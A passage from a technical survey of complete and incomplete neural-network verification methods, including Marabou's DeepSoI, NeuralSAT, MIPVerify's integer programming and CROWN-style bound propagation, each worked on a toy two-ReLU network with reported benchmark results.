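E = min(h − z, h).

The first term is the error if the neuron is on, when h should equal z. The second is the error if it is off, when h should be 0. Inside Planet's triangle neither term can be negative, and E is 0 exactly when h = max(0, z). The sum of infeasibilities is the total of E over all ReLUs. A point in the relaxed problem where the sum is 0 is therefore a real counterexample, and if the smallest possible sum is above 0, no counterexample exists.

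A linear-programming solver can't minimize this sum directly, because of the "min" in each term. It can if someone first picks one of the two terms for every ReLU, which amounts to guessing an activation pattern. The toy query y ≥ 2.5 has four patterns:

- on, on: the cost is y − 2·x1, at least 0.5
- on, off: the cost is y − x1 − x2, at least 0.5
- off, on: the cost is y − x1 + x2, at least 0.5
- off, off: the cost is y, at least 2.5

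None reaches 0, so the property holds. The 0.5 is the same error that Reluplex was passing back and forth.

With n ReLUs there are again 2^n patterns, so the procedure, called DeepSoI, samples them. It starts from the pattern suggested by a solution of the relaxed problem, flips one randomly chosen ReLU and solves the new linear program. It always accepts a flip that lowers the objective value. To escape local minima, it also accepts a flip that raises the value by Δ with probability e^(−10Δ), or 37% of the time for a rise of 0.1. After two rejections it stops sampling and splits on the ReLU whose flips have changed the objective value most. Sampling can find a counterexample, but in practice a proof still depends on splitting.

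Wu and colleagues tested this on 990 queries over 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, giving each query one processor thread and one hour. Marabou solved 463 queries with ordinary linear programs, 711 with the new objective and the same splitting rule, and 730 when the new splitting rule was added. On one network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, the number solved rose from 2 to 70 out of 90. All versions started from the same bounds, so most of the improvement came from the new objective. The method is stronger at falsifying properties than at proving them. Compared with ERAN, a strong verifier that also runs on a CPU, an enlarged version of the method did much better on queries with a counterexample and about equally well on the rest.

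DeepSoI later became Marabou's default. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the rebuilt tool, which also recomputes bounds through the whole network at every new search state. A split now changes only variable bounds and adds no equations, a change that cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. On 745 queries from four applications, the new version was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, ahead of every other tool that ran on a CPU.

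Marabou can also produce proofs that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the solver. By the Farkas lemma, if a system of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds. In the toy network with both ReLUs on, adding up the equations gives y − 2·x1 = 0, while the bounds require y − 2·x1 ≥ 0.5. A full certificate is a tree of splits with one such contradiction at each leaf. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu instances, with 1.46 million leaves in total. Its built-in checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the leaves, and a trusted SMT solver handled the rest. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports shrinking such proofs by a factor of about ten.

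### NeuralSAT: learning from failed branches

When Reluplex abandons a branch, it keeps no lasting record of why the branch failed, so it can run into the same impossible combination of choices elsewhere in the search. Modern SAT solvers avoid this by clause learning. They identify which choices caused the failure and add a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination for the rest of the search.

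Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built NeuralSAT around this idea. Each ReLU has a variable that is true when the ReLU is on and false when it is off. Each time NeuralSAT chooses a value for a variable, it uses a linear-programming solver and a bound computation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If the bounds also determine whether other ReLUs are on or off, NeuralSAT fixes those too.

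Suppose the solver has set neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off and neuron 3 off, and finds that no counterexample is left. Suppose the analysis then shows that neuron 1 played no part in this. The solver records the clause

neuron 2 on, or neuron 3 on.

The solver later moves to the other half of the search, where neuron 1 is off. When it sets neuron 2 off there, the clause immediately forces neuron 3 on, so the solver never explores the branch where neurons 2 and 3 are both off. Without the clause, it would have to explore that branch and refute it a second time.

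Clauses also combine into new ones. Take four rules among five neurons:

- If 1 is on, 2 is on.
- If 1 is on and 5 is off, 3 is on.
- If 2 is on, 4 is on.
- 3 and 4 can't both be on.

If 5 is off and the solver turns 1 on, the first three rules force 2, 3 and 4 on, which breaks the fourth rule. Tracing the chain backwards gives a fifth rule, that 1 is off or 5 is on. If the solver had turned 5 off at its third choice and 1 on at its sixth, it can now return directly to the third, where the new rule forces 1 off.

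A clause over c of a network's n neurons rules out 2^(n−c) activation patterns. Duong and colleagues point out that in their largest network, with 62,464 neurons and clauses of 16 neurons on average, a single clause rules out 2^62448 patterns. That is only one in 65,536 of all the patterns, while a clause over two neurons would rule out a quarter. Short clauses therefore matter most, and learning them requires bounds tight enough to show that a few neurons alone cause the conflict.

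NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 branches or 50 seconds, discarding all its choices and beginning again in a different order but keeping the clauses it has learned. On 60 hard image-classification problems, it solved 58 with up to three restarts and 38 without. Duong and colleagues take this as evidence for combining clause learning with restarts, which is reasonable, since a restart without clauses would carry nothing over. But both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the clauses contributed by themselves.

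Clause learning in neural network verifiers was also older than NeuralSAT. Ehlers describes how Planet learned clauses and shortened them. It relaxed the constraints for all the fixed neurons, found which neurons contributed most to the conflict, and kept only those in the clause. Duong and colleagues nevertheless write that Planet and Reluplex sacrificed the benefit of clause learning.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists parallel search and new restart strategies among the additions to NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT placed second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, and the two competition reports list the same version of its code. Marabou was not ranked in either year.

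Its developers had been working on clause learning as well. The proof-minimization paper suggests deriving clauses from shortened proofs, since a proof that mentions fewer splits gives a shorter clause, and *PICID* (2025) introduces proof-driven clause learning. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in the next. This is sound when both queries concern the same network and the second query's input region and forbidden outputs lie inside those of the first. For example, if no counterexample within distance 0.1 of an image has neurons 2 and 3 both off, none within 0.05 does either. Searching for the largest safe distance involves many such nested queries.

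### Sequential steps and loose bounds

Simplex is hard to speed up with modern hardware because each pivot rewrites the tableau that the next pivot needs, so the steps of one subproblem have to run in order. Marabou can spread separate subproblems over several CPU cores, but this gives far less parallelism than a GPU, which carries out thousands of simple operations at once. The tableau also grows with the network, because every neuron adds an equation. In 2024, Marabou's developers still listed GPU support as future work, and they planned to add it to the bound computations while keeping simplex on the CPU.

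Reluplex was also limited by loose bounds. It tightens bounds one equation at a time, without accounting for how the variables in that equation depend on each other. Each layer's ranges are computed from the loose ranges of the layer before, so they widen with depth. Wider ranges leave more ReLUs unstable, and the solver then has to split on ReLUs that tighter bounds would have shown to be always active or always inactive.

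NeuralSAT avoids much of both problems by borrowing. It takes its bounds from LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, and computes them on a GPU for large networks. In the 2023 comparison by Duong and colleagues, the results were:

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved, falsified | All five benchmarks: proved, falsified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139, 46 | 452, 133 |
| NeuralSAT | 137, 47 | 411, 136 |
| Marabou (2021 version) | 138, 46 | 173, 66 |

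The three tools perform about equally on the small ACAS Xu networks. They differ more on networks with thousands of neurons, where NeuralSAT outperforms Marabou. Duong and colleagues attribute this lead to clause learning, but the comparison is not enough to confirm that. Marabou has no results on the three benchmarks with the largest networks, and on one of them it returned errors for every problem. The two tools also used different bounds and hardware. α,β-CROWN, which used the same family of bounds as NeuralSAT but learned no clauses, proved 41 more properties than NeuralSAT.

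## Mixed-integer programming

Gurobi, the commercial solver that was slightly faster than Planet once Ehlers gave it Planet's constraints, is a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs, a standard tool for planning and scheduling. Such a program has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the best known algorithms for these programs take exponential time in the worst case. Solvers are often much faster in practice, and anyone who can write a verification problem in this form can use them unmodified.

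### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

Take a ReLU with weighted sum z, output h and pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear and needs no special treatment. An unstable ReLU gets a binary variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this forces h = z, and the third constraint only requires h ≤ u, which holds anyway. When a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last constraint becomes h ≤ z − l, which is always true here because z is never below l. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

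This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that textbooks write in place of u and −l. Any constants that enclose z give the same exact answer, but their size can greatly affect the running time.

This is because of how solvers work. A solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a given z, the largest h this relaxation allows is u·(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of Planet's triangle. If the result doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a variable a with a fractional value, solves one linear program with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and keeps splitting as needed.

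### Solving the two-ReLU network

In the toy network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the property is y = h1 + h2 ≤ 2.5. With the bounds l = −2 and u = 2, each neuron gets the constraints h ≤ 2·a and h ≤ z + 2·(1 − a). The relaxation is the same as Planet's, so it again gives y ≤ 3. It reaches 3, for example, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, with both binary variables at 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The real network has h1 = h2 = 1 at that input.

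Since 3 is above 2.5, the solver has to branch. The table also shows the effect of using bounds of −10 and 10, which are correct but loose. The relaxation then allows h up to z/2 + 5.

| Fixed so far | Largest y with bounds [−2, 2] | Largest y with bounds [−10, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 11 |
| a1 = 0 | 2 | 6 |
| a1 = 1 | 3 | 7 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a1 = 0, a2 = 0 | not needed | 0 |
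| a1 = 0, a2 = 1 | not needed | 2 |

Both columns end with the true maximum of 2. With tight bounds, the branch a1 = 0 closes immediately and the solver needs five linear programs. With loose bounds, no branch closes until both ReLUs are fixed, so the solver visits all four activation patterns and needs seven. The difference is small here, but it can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Tight bounds also remove binary variables. On the smaller input region from the first section, both ReLUs are always on, so a solver with tight bounds has nothing to branch on, while a solver given bounds of ±10 starts with two binary variables.

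Large constants also cause rounding problems. Solvers use floating-point numbers and accept any value of a within a small tolerance of a whole number. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and u is 100,000, a ReLU that counts as off can still output 1. Rounding can also hide a real counterexample, so *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) allowed small errors in the equations between layers, totaling at most 10^−6 over the whole network, or 10^−4 when some inputs were binary.

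### MIPVerify

Several groups published encodings of this kind in 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti used one "sufficiently large" M. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess) computed a separate M for each neuron. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo) gave each neuron its own lower and upper bound.

MIPVerify was the version that lasted. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake presented it in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first released in 2017 and published in final form in 2019. Liu and colleagues describe it as a direct extension of Lomuscio and Maganti's tool. Its main addition is the work it does before the solver starts.

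MIPVerify computes bounds in stages. It begins with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. If this shows that a ReLU is always on or always off, MIPVerify stops there, since a better bound would change nothing. It solves linear programs only for the remaining neurons, to find the smallest and largest possible z. It computes all these bounds only over the small neighborhood of the given image. It also drops any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

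None of the earlier tools had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each idea by removing it from their own tool. They used a network with 4,804 ReLUs that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Mean seconds computing bounds | Mean seconds solving | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% |
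| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Bounds over all possible images | 1.49, plus 3,593 once | 56.47 | 0.47% |
| Bounds −M and M instead of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 3.00% |

Using the larger of −l and u as M, as in the last row, can loosen the relaxation considerably. For a ReLU with bounds −0.1 and 10, the relaxation allows an output of up to about 0.1 at z = 0, but widening the bounds to ±10 raises that to 5. Nearly all the extra time went into computing bounds, presumably because loose constraints in one layer leave more neurons unstable in the next, and each unstable neuron needs its own linear programs.

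Tjeng and colleagues also compared MIPVerify with Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that makes a digit classifier give a chosen wrong answer. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster on small networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The larger experiments covered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, with a time limit of 20 minutes per image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. In the table, "falsified" includes images that the network misclassifies even without any change.

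| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | ε | Proved | Falsified | Undecided | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, same layout, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 92.79% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 136 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 97.26% | 2.73% | 0.01% | 46 |
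| MNIST, one hidden layer, another kind of certified training | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified training | 6,244 | 371 | 2/255 | 49.80% | 49.84% | 0.36% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 22.40% | 77.29% | 0.31% | 15 |

Certified training, covered in a later section, makes a network's robustness easier to prove. The smallest network in the table was the slowest to verify, and more than half of its ReLUs were unstable. For the first network, more than 95% of the images needed no branching, because the bounds and a single relaxation were enough.

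The network in the last row was the largest that a complete verifier had handled at the time. Tjeng and colleagues say that no earlier complete verifier had handled a network within several orders of magnitude of 100,000 ReLUs. But this network misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images. The result shows that integer programming can handle a very large network if almost all of its ReLUs are stable, but it is little evidence about networks of that size that classify well.

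Exact verification also made it possible to measure how many vulnerable images an attack misses. On an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.4, a standard gradient attack succeeded on 39.22% of images, but 48.98% were actually vulnerable. The attack had therefore missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images.

Speed also depended on the solver. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with the open-source solver GLPK, the mean time on the first network rose from 3.5 to 36 seconds, and the solver timed out on almost 4% of the images.

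### Constraints that use a neuron's inputs

Even with exact bounds, the relaxation of the toy network gives 3 when the true maximum is 2. The big-M constraints on h1 depend on x1 and x2 only through z1. Using the inputs directly gives tighter bounds. Since x1 is at most 1, z1 is at most 1 + x2. That bound is never negative, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2 as well. In the same way, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property with a single linear program and no branching.

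Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, worked out every constraint of this type. Suppose a neuron has weights w_i, bias b and inputs x_i between L_i and U_i. For each subset I of its inputs there is one constraint:

h ≤ Σ_(i in I) w_i·(x_i − L_i·(1 − a)) + (b + Σ_(i not in I) w_i·U_i)·a

(For a negative weight, L_i and U_i are swapped.) If I contains every input, this is the big-M constraint h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), and if I is empty, it is h ≤ u·a. In the toy network, the subset containing only x2 gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2. Anderson and colleagues proved that the full family gives the tightest possible linear relaxation of a single ReLU whose inputs range over a box, though not of several ReLUs together. A neuron with n inputs has 2^n such constraints, too many to write down. But a solver can find the most violated one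 in time proportional to n, so it can start from the big-M encoding and add only constraints that the current solution violates. These added constraints are called cutting planes, or cuts.

On 100 robustness questions about an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, the new cuts reduced the average time from 1,233 seconds to 174. Plain big-M with Gurobi's own cuts failed to finish 79 of the 100 within half an hour. The gain was smaller on a network with about 3,600 ReLUs, where Anderson and colleagues measured only the first bound, before any branching. The new cuts lowered this bound from 302 to 255 in 8 seconds, while Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 in ten minutes. Both were still far from a proof, which requires a bound below 0.

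### SMT and integer programming as one algorithm

Reluplex, Planet and integer-programming solvers came from different research communities, but Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that all of them perform branch and bound. To see this, rewrite the property as a single number, the margin, which is negative exactly at counterexamples. In the toy network the margin is 2.5 − y. Then:

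1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current part of the problem, which at the start is all of it.
2. If the bound is positive, this part contains no counterexample, so discard it.
3. Otherwise, look for an actual input with a negative margin. If there is one, the property is false.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the part and repeat the procedure on the pieces.

The remaining choices are the relaxation, the splitting rule and the search order. Reluplex has the loosest relaxation, since it limits h only by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u. It splits on the ReLUs it has repaired most often. Planet uses the triangle relaxation and has no rule for which ReLU to split first. An integer-programming solver also starts from the triangle relaxation, adds its own cuts and splits on binary variables.

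In this view, the parts of a verifier are interchangeable, and Bunel and colleagues tried new combinations. The best of these, BaBSB, splits the range of one input in half instead of fixing a ReLU. It quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and chooses the split with the largest estimate. It then recomputes all pre-activation bounds for each half, whereas Planet keeps the relaxation it built at the start.

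Each method was given 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and up to two hours for each. Reluplex, the best existing method, settled 149. BaBSB settled 185 with half the time. It spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each part, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, 0.017 for the integer-programming solver and 0.0015 for Planet. BaBSB spent about 1,200 times as long on each part as Planet, but it settled more properties because it needed far fewer parts.

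Much of the gain came from recomputing the bounds. A variant that split on ReLUs, as Planet does, but rebuilt the relaxation after every split clearly beat Planet. Splitting on inputs made little difference by itself, but it made fast estimates possible, and using these to choose splits reduced the number of parts about tenfold.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The new methods used Gurobi to solve their linear programs, while Reluplex and Planet used the slower GLPK. ACAS Xu also has only five inputs to split, which suits BaBSB. On Ehlers's 500 vehicle-collision queries, which use a shallower network, most methods finished everything in about ten seconds.

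Reluplex beat integer programming on ACAS Xu, although it had lost by a factor of at least 100 on digits. A likely explanation is that the ACAS Xu rules cover wide ranges of inputs, while robustness questions about images cover narrow ones. Wide ranges produce loose bounds, which badly weaken the big-M encoding.

### Integer programming in 2026

Integer programming is now mostly one component of larger tools. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses it on smaller networks, after computing tight pre-activation bounds by a faster method. MIPVerify followed the same two steps, but α,β-CROWN has a better method for the first. Of the 13 tools in the competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are listed as requiring a Gurobi license, and for one more the license is listed as optional. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds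 on MIPVerify's encoding to verify the neighborhoods of several images at once.

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, replaced the binary variables. They write each unstable ReLU as

z = p − q, h = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0.

Because the product is 0, at least one of p and q must be 0. If q = 0, the ReLU is on and h = z, and if p = 0, it is off. This encoding is as exact as big-M, apart from a small numerical tolerance on the product, but the product makes the problem nonlinear. A nonlinear solver can quickly find a good solution without establishing whether it is the best one. Every solution corresponds to a real input, so its margin is an upper bound on the smallest margin, and a negative margin gives a counterexample.

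E-Globe combines this search with lower bounds from β-CROWN, a GPU method explained in a later section, and splits on unstable ReLUs until the two bounds are close enough. Each split changes only a few constraints, so the nonlinear solver can restart from its previous solution, which made the solver two to five times faster in a test on one case. E-Globe also prioritizes splits that match the solution's on/off pattern, since the true minimum is probably nearby.

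On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, the search's upper bounds were about 0.003 from the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for a gradient attack. The search was also much faster than solving the integer program exactly. With more than about 120 binary variables, the exact solve typically took 100 times as long, and many runs hit the limit of 2,500 seconds. But solving exactly also requires a proof that no better solution exists, which is harder than finding a good one.

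For the whole system, Li and colleagues report speedups of 100 to 1,000 times over integer programming, depending on how large a gap between the bounds they accept. They measured this on one hard image that took integer programming more than 2,000 seconds. The networks had two hidden layers with 50 or 256 neurons each, much smaller than most of those MIPVerify handled. Li and colleagues also class E-Globe as formally incomplete, because it can stop with a lower bound below 0 and an upper bound above it, which leaves the property undecided. (Their printed pseudocode also takes the larger of the two halves' lower bounds as a bound for the whole region, which would be unsound. The accompanying text says that the update uses all remaining parts, so this may be a misprint.)

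## Bound propagation: intervals, linear relaxations and CROWN

α,β-CROWN computes its pre-activation bounds with a faster method, bound propagation, which passes intervals or linear inequalities through the layers of a network to compute guaranteed bounds on every neuron and output without calling a solver. On its own, bound propagation is sound but incomplete, but it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast.

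### Intervals

The simplest version gives each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose the previous layer's outputs lie between l_prev and u_prev. Split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has 0 elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Then

- l = W⁺ · l_prev + W⁻ · u_prev + b
- u = W⁺ · u_prev + W⁻ · l_prev + b

Multiplying by a weight keeps the upper and lower bounds in order unless the weight is negative, which swaps them. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0. Propagating the bounds through the network takes only a few times as much computation as running it once.

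On the toy network, intervals give the bound y ≤ 4 from the first section, which leaves the property y ≤ 2.5 open.

Intervals are loose because they ignore that neurons share inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums as the toy network. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the total never exceeds 2, but adding the two intervals gives an upper bound of 4.

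Their experiments also show how fast this error can grow with depth. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, they replaced some of the tighter bounds inside the network with intervals and measured how far the output bounds moved. With two layers the output bounds barely changed, because there were no tighter bounds to replace. With four layers they moved by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792.

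### One line above, one line below

Planet's triangle relaxation does better because it keeps the connection between h and z. Its upper edge, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), is h ≤ z/2 + 1 for both toy neurons. Adding the two inequalities cancels x2, which intervals can't do, and gives the earlier bound y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which is still above 2.5.

The lower side of the triangle consists of two lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and choosing the best mixture of them for every neuron takes a linear program. Bound propagation keeps only one lower line per neuron,

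h ≥ a·z, with a between 0 and 1.

Any slope a in that range gives a valid lower bound, because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. With one line below each ReLU and one above, a verifier can bound the whole network by substitution alone.

### The backward pass of CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, called their version of this substitution CROWN. It starts at the output and works back to the input. To find an upper bound on an output f:

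1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, f = A·h + c. At the start, A is the row of output weights and c is the output bias.
2. Replace each h_j with a line. If its coefficient A_j is positive, a larger h_j makes f larger, so use the upper line. If A_j is negative, use the lower line.
3. Replace each z_j with its definition, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, and collect the terms.
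4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.

Steps 2 and 3 together amount to one formula per layer:

- A_new = A · D · W
- c_new = c + A · (D · b + t)

Here D is a diagonal matrix with one slope for each neuron, and t holds the constants of the lines. For an unstable neuron:

- if A_j ≥ 0, then D_j = u_j/(u_j − l_j) and t_j = −l_j·u_j/(u_j − l_j)
- if A_j < 0, then D_j = a_j and t_j = 0

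A ReLU that is always on has D_j = 1, one that is always off has D_j = 0, and both have t_j = 0. For a lower bound on f, the two lines change places.

At the end, f(x) ≤ A·x + c holds for every x in the input region. If the region contains all inputs within ε of x0 in each coordinate, the largest value of the right-hand side is

A·x0 + ε·‖A‖₁ + c,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. Zhang and colleagues give a similar formula for other ways of measuring distance, and it is still in everyday use. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies it to networks that encode data for transmission.

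For the toy network, the pass has a single step. The output weights A = (1, 1) are both positive, so both neurons get their upper lines, with slope ½ and constant 1. Multiplying through gives A_new = (1, 0) and c_new = 2, so y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which here is exactly the bound from the linear program.

The final expression also gives a candidate counterexample. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) run the network at that point to check whether it is a counterexample. In the toy network, the linear bound reaches 3 at x1 = 1, where y is actually 2, so the gap comes entirely from the relaxation.

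The formula requires l and u for every hidden neuron. CROWN computes these bounds layer by layer, starting from the first, by treating each neuron as an output and running the same backward pass from it.

It also needs a slope for each lower line. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN uses slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer. With CROWN, the average distance within which they could rule out a given wrong label rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds on one processor core.

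The method works for any activation function that fits between two lines, not just ReLU. For sigmoid and tanh, Zhang and colleagues used tangents and chords of the curve as these lines, which took about 20% longer than for ReLU networks. Later work extended the idea to transformers, which a later section covers.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), Singh, Gehr and colleagues arrived at essentially the same algorithm from program analysis and named it DeepPoly. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), DeepPoly stores lower and upper numeric bounds for each neuron, along with lower and upper linear expressions in earlier neurons. It computes the numeric bounds by back-substitution, which is another name for the backward pass, and accounts for floating-point rounding. Singh and colleagues combined DeepPoly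 with a subdivision of the input region and proved, for the first time, that a network's answer stayed the same under rotations of the image.

### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

CROWN picks each slope from l and u alone. The line with the smallest area isn't always the line that gives the best bound, and the toy network has an example. Take the difference h1 − h2 instead of the sum. The coefficient of h2 is negative, so h2 gets its lower line, a·z2:

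h1 − h2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 − a·z2 = (½ − a)·x1 + (½ + a)·x2 + 1

| Slope a | Upper bound on h1 − h2 | Its largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | x2 + 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | −x1/4 + 5·x2/4 + 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −x1/2 + 3·x2/2 + 1 | 3 |

Both neurons have u = |l|, so CROWN's rule selects slope 1 and the bound is 3, which is looser than the plain interval bound of 2 − 0 = 2. Slope 0 also gives 2, the exact maximum, reached at x1 = x2 = 1.

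α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Fast and Complete*, treats every slope as a parameter and tunes it by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights. In the example, the bound is 2a + 1 whenever a is above ½, so its derivative is 2. Starting from a = 1, one step of size 0.25 moves a to 0.5, and the bound falls from 3 to 2. If a step takes a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, α-CROWN moves it back to the nearest end. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps without losing soundness.

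(The formula that Xu and colleagues print for the lower bound minimizes over the slopes. This must be a slip, since the aim is the highest valid lower bound.)

Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program over the triangles, because the slopes in early layers also determine the pre-activation bounds l and u in later ones. If those bounds are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same result as the linear program, and gradient steps may stop short of that.

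Suppose the toy network had another hidden layer, with a neuron whose weighted sum is h1 − h2 − 2.2. With slope 1 in the first layer, the upper bound on this sum is 0.8, so the new neuron is unstable and needs its own relaxation. With slope 0, the upper bound is −0.2, so the neuron is always off. Gradient steps on the first layer's slopes can find this tighter bound. A linear program that starts from the bound of 0.8 has to keep it, because turning l and u into variables would make the problem nonlinear.

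In one test, Xu and colleagues tracked α-CROWN over 200 gradient steps. Its bounds quickly became tighter than those from a linear program built on CROWN's untuned bounds, but a new linear program built on the tuned bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

None of this helps prove y ≤ 2.5. Both output weights are positive, so the pass uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed, and the upper bound stays at 3.

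### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The obstacle extends beyond this one network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that replace each activation function with a convex set of pairs (z, h), one neuron at a time. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle, so no method of this kind can give a tighter result than the linear program over the triangles, given the same pre-activation bounds. The paper also proves that the same limit applies to a family of methods based on the dual problem.

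α-CROWN's advantage over linear programs doesn't break this rule. It can beat a linear program that starts from cheap bounds, but not one in which every pre-activation bound is itself the best that the triangles allow.

To find out how much improvement was possible within that limit, Salman and colleagues computed the best triangle bounds exactly, solving separate linear programs for every neuron. This took more than 22 years of processor time in total, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It lists the share of test images that are certainly vulnerable or misclassified, and the share that each method failed to prove robust. The integer-programming column comes from MIPVerify with a one-hour limit.

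| Training | ε | Certainly vulnerable | Unproved by integer programming | Unproved by the best triangle bounds | Unproved by a fast method with fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacks | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

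In the first row, the best triangle bounds leave 26.41% of the images undecided, and integer programming proves about half of those robust. The triangle bounds improve on the fast method by roughly nine percentage points, but a larger gap to the true figure remains. Certified training, as in the last row, produces networks on which even the fast method comes within four points of the true figure, so how much the limit matters depends on the network.

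### Past the limit

One way around it is to split on unstable ReLUs, which the next section covers. Another is to relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as in the constraints of Anderson and colleagues, which gave y ≤ 2 on the toy network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds such constraints into a fast propagation method and reports that this method proved more than the best possible triangle method could.

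A multi-neuron relaxation goes further and puts several ReLUs into one inequality. For each neuron of the toy network separately, the upper line says that h − z/2 is at most 1. Adding the two gives at most 2. But the two neurons can't both reach their limits at the same input, and the four on/off cases show how much they can reach together:

| h1 | h2 | (h1 − z1/2) + (h2 − z2/2) | Largest value |
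|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 | 1 |
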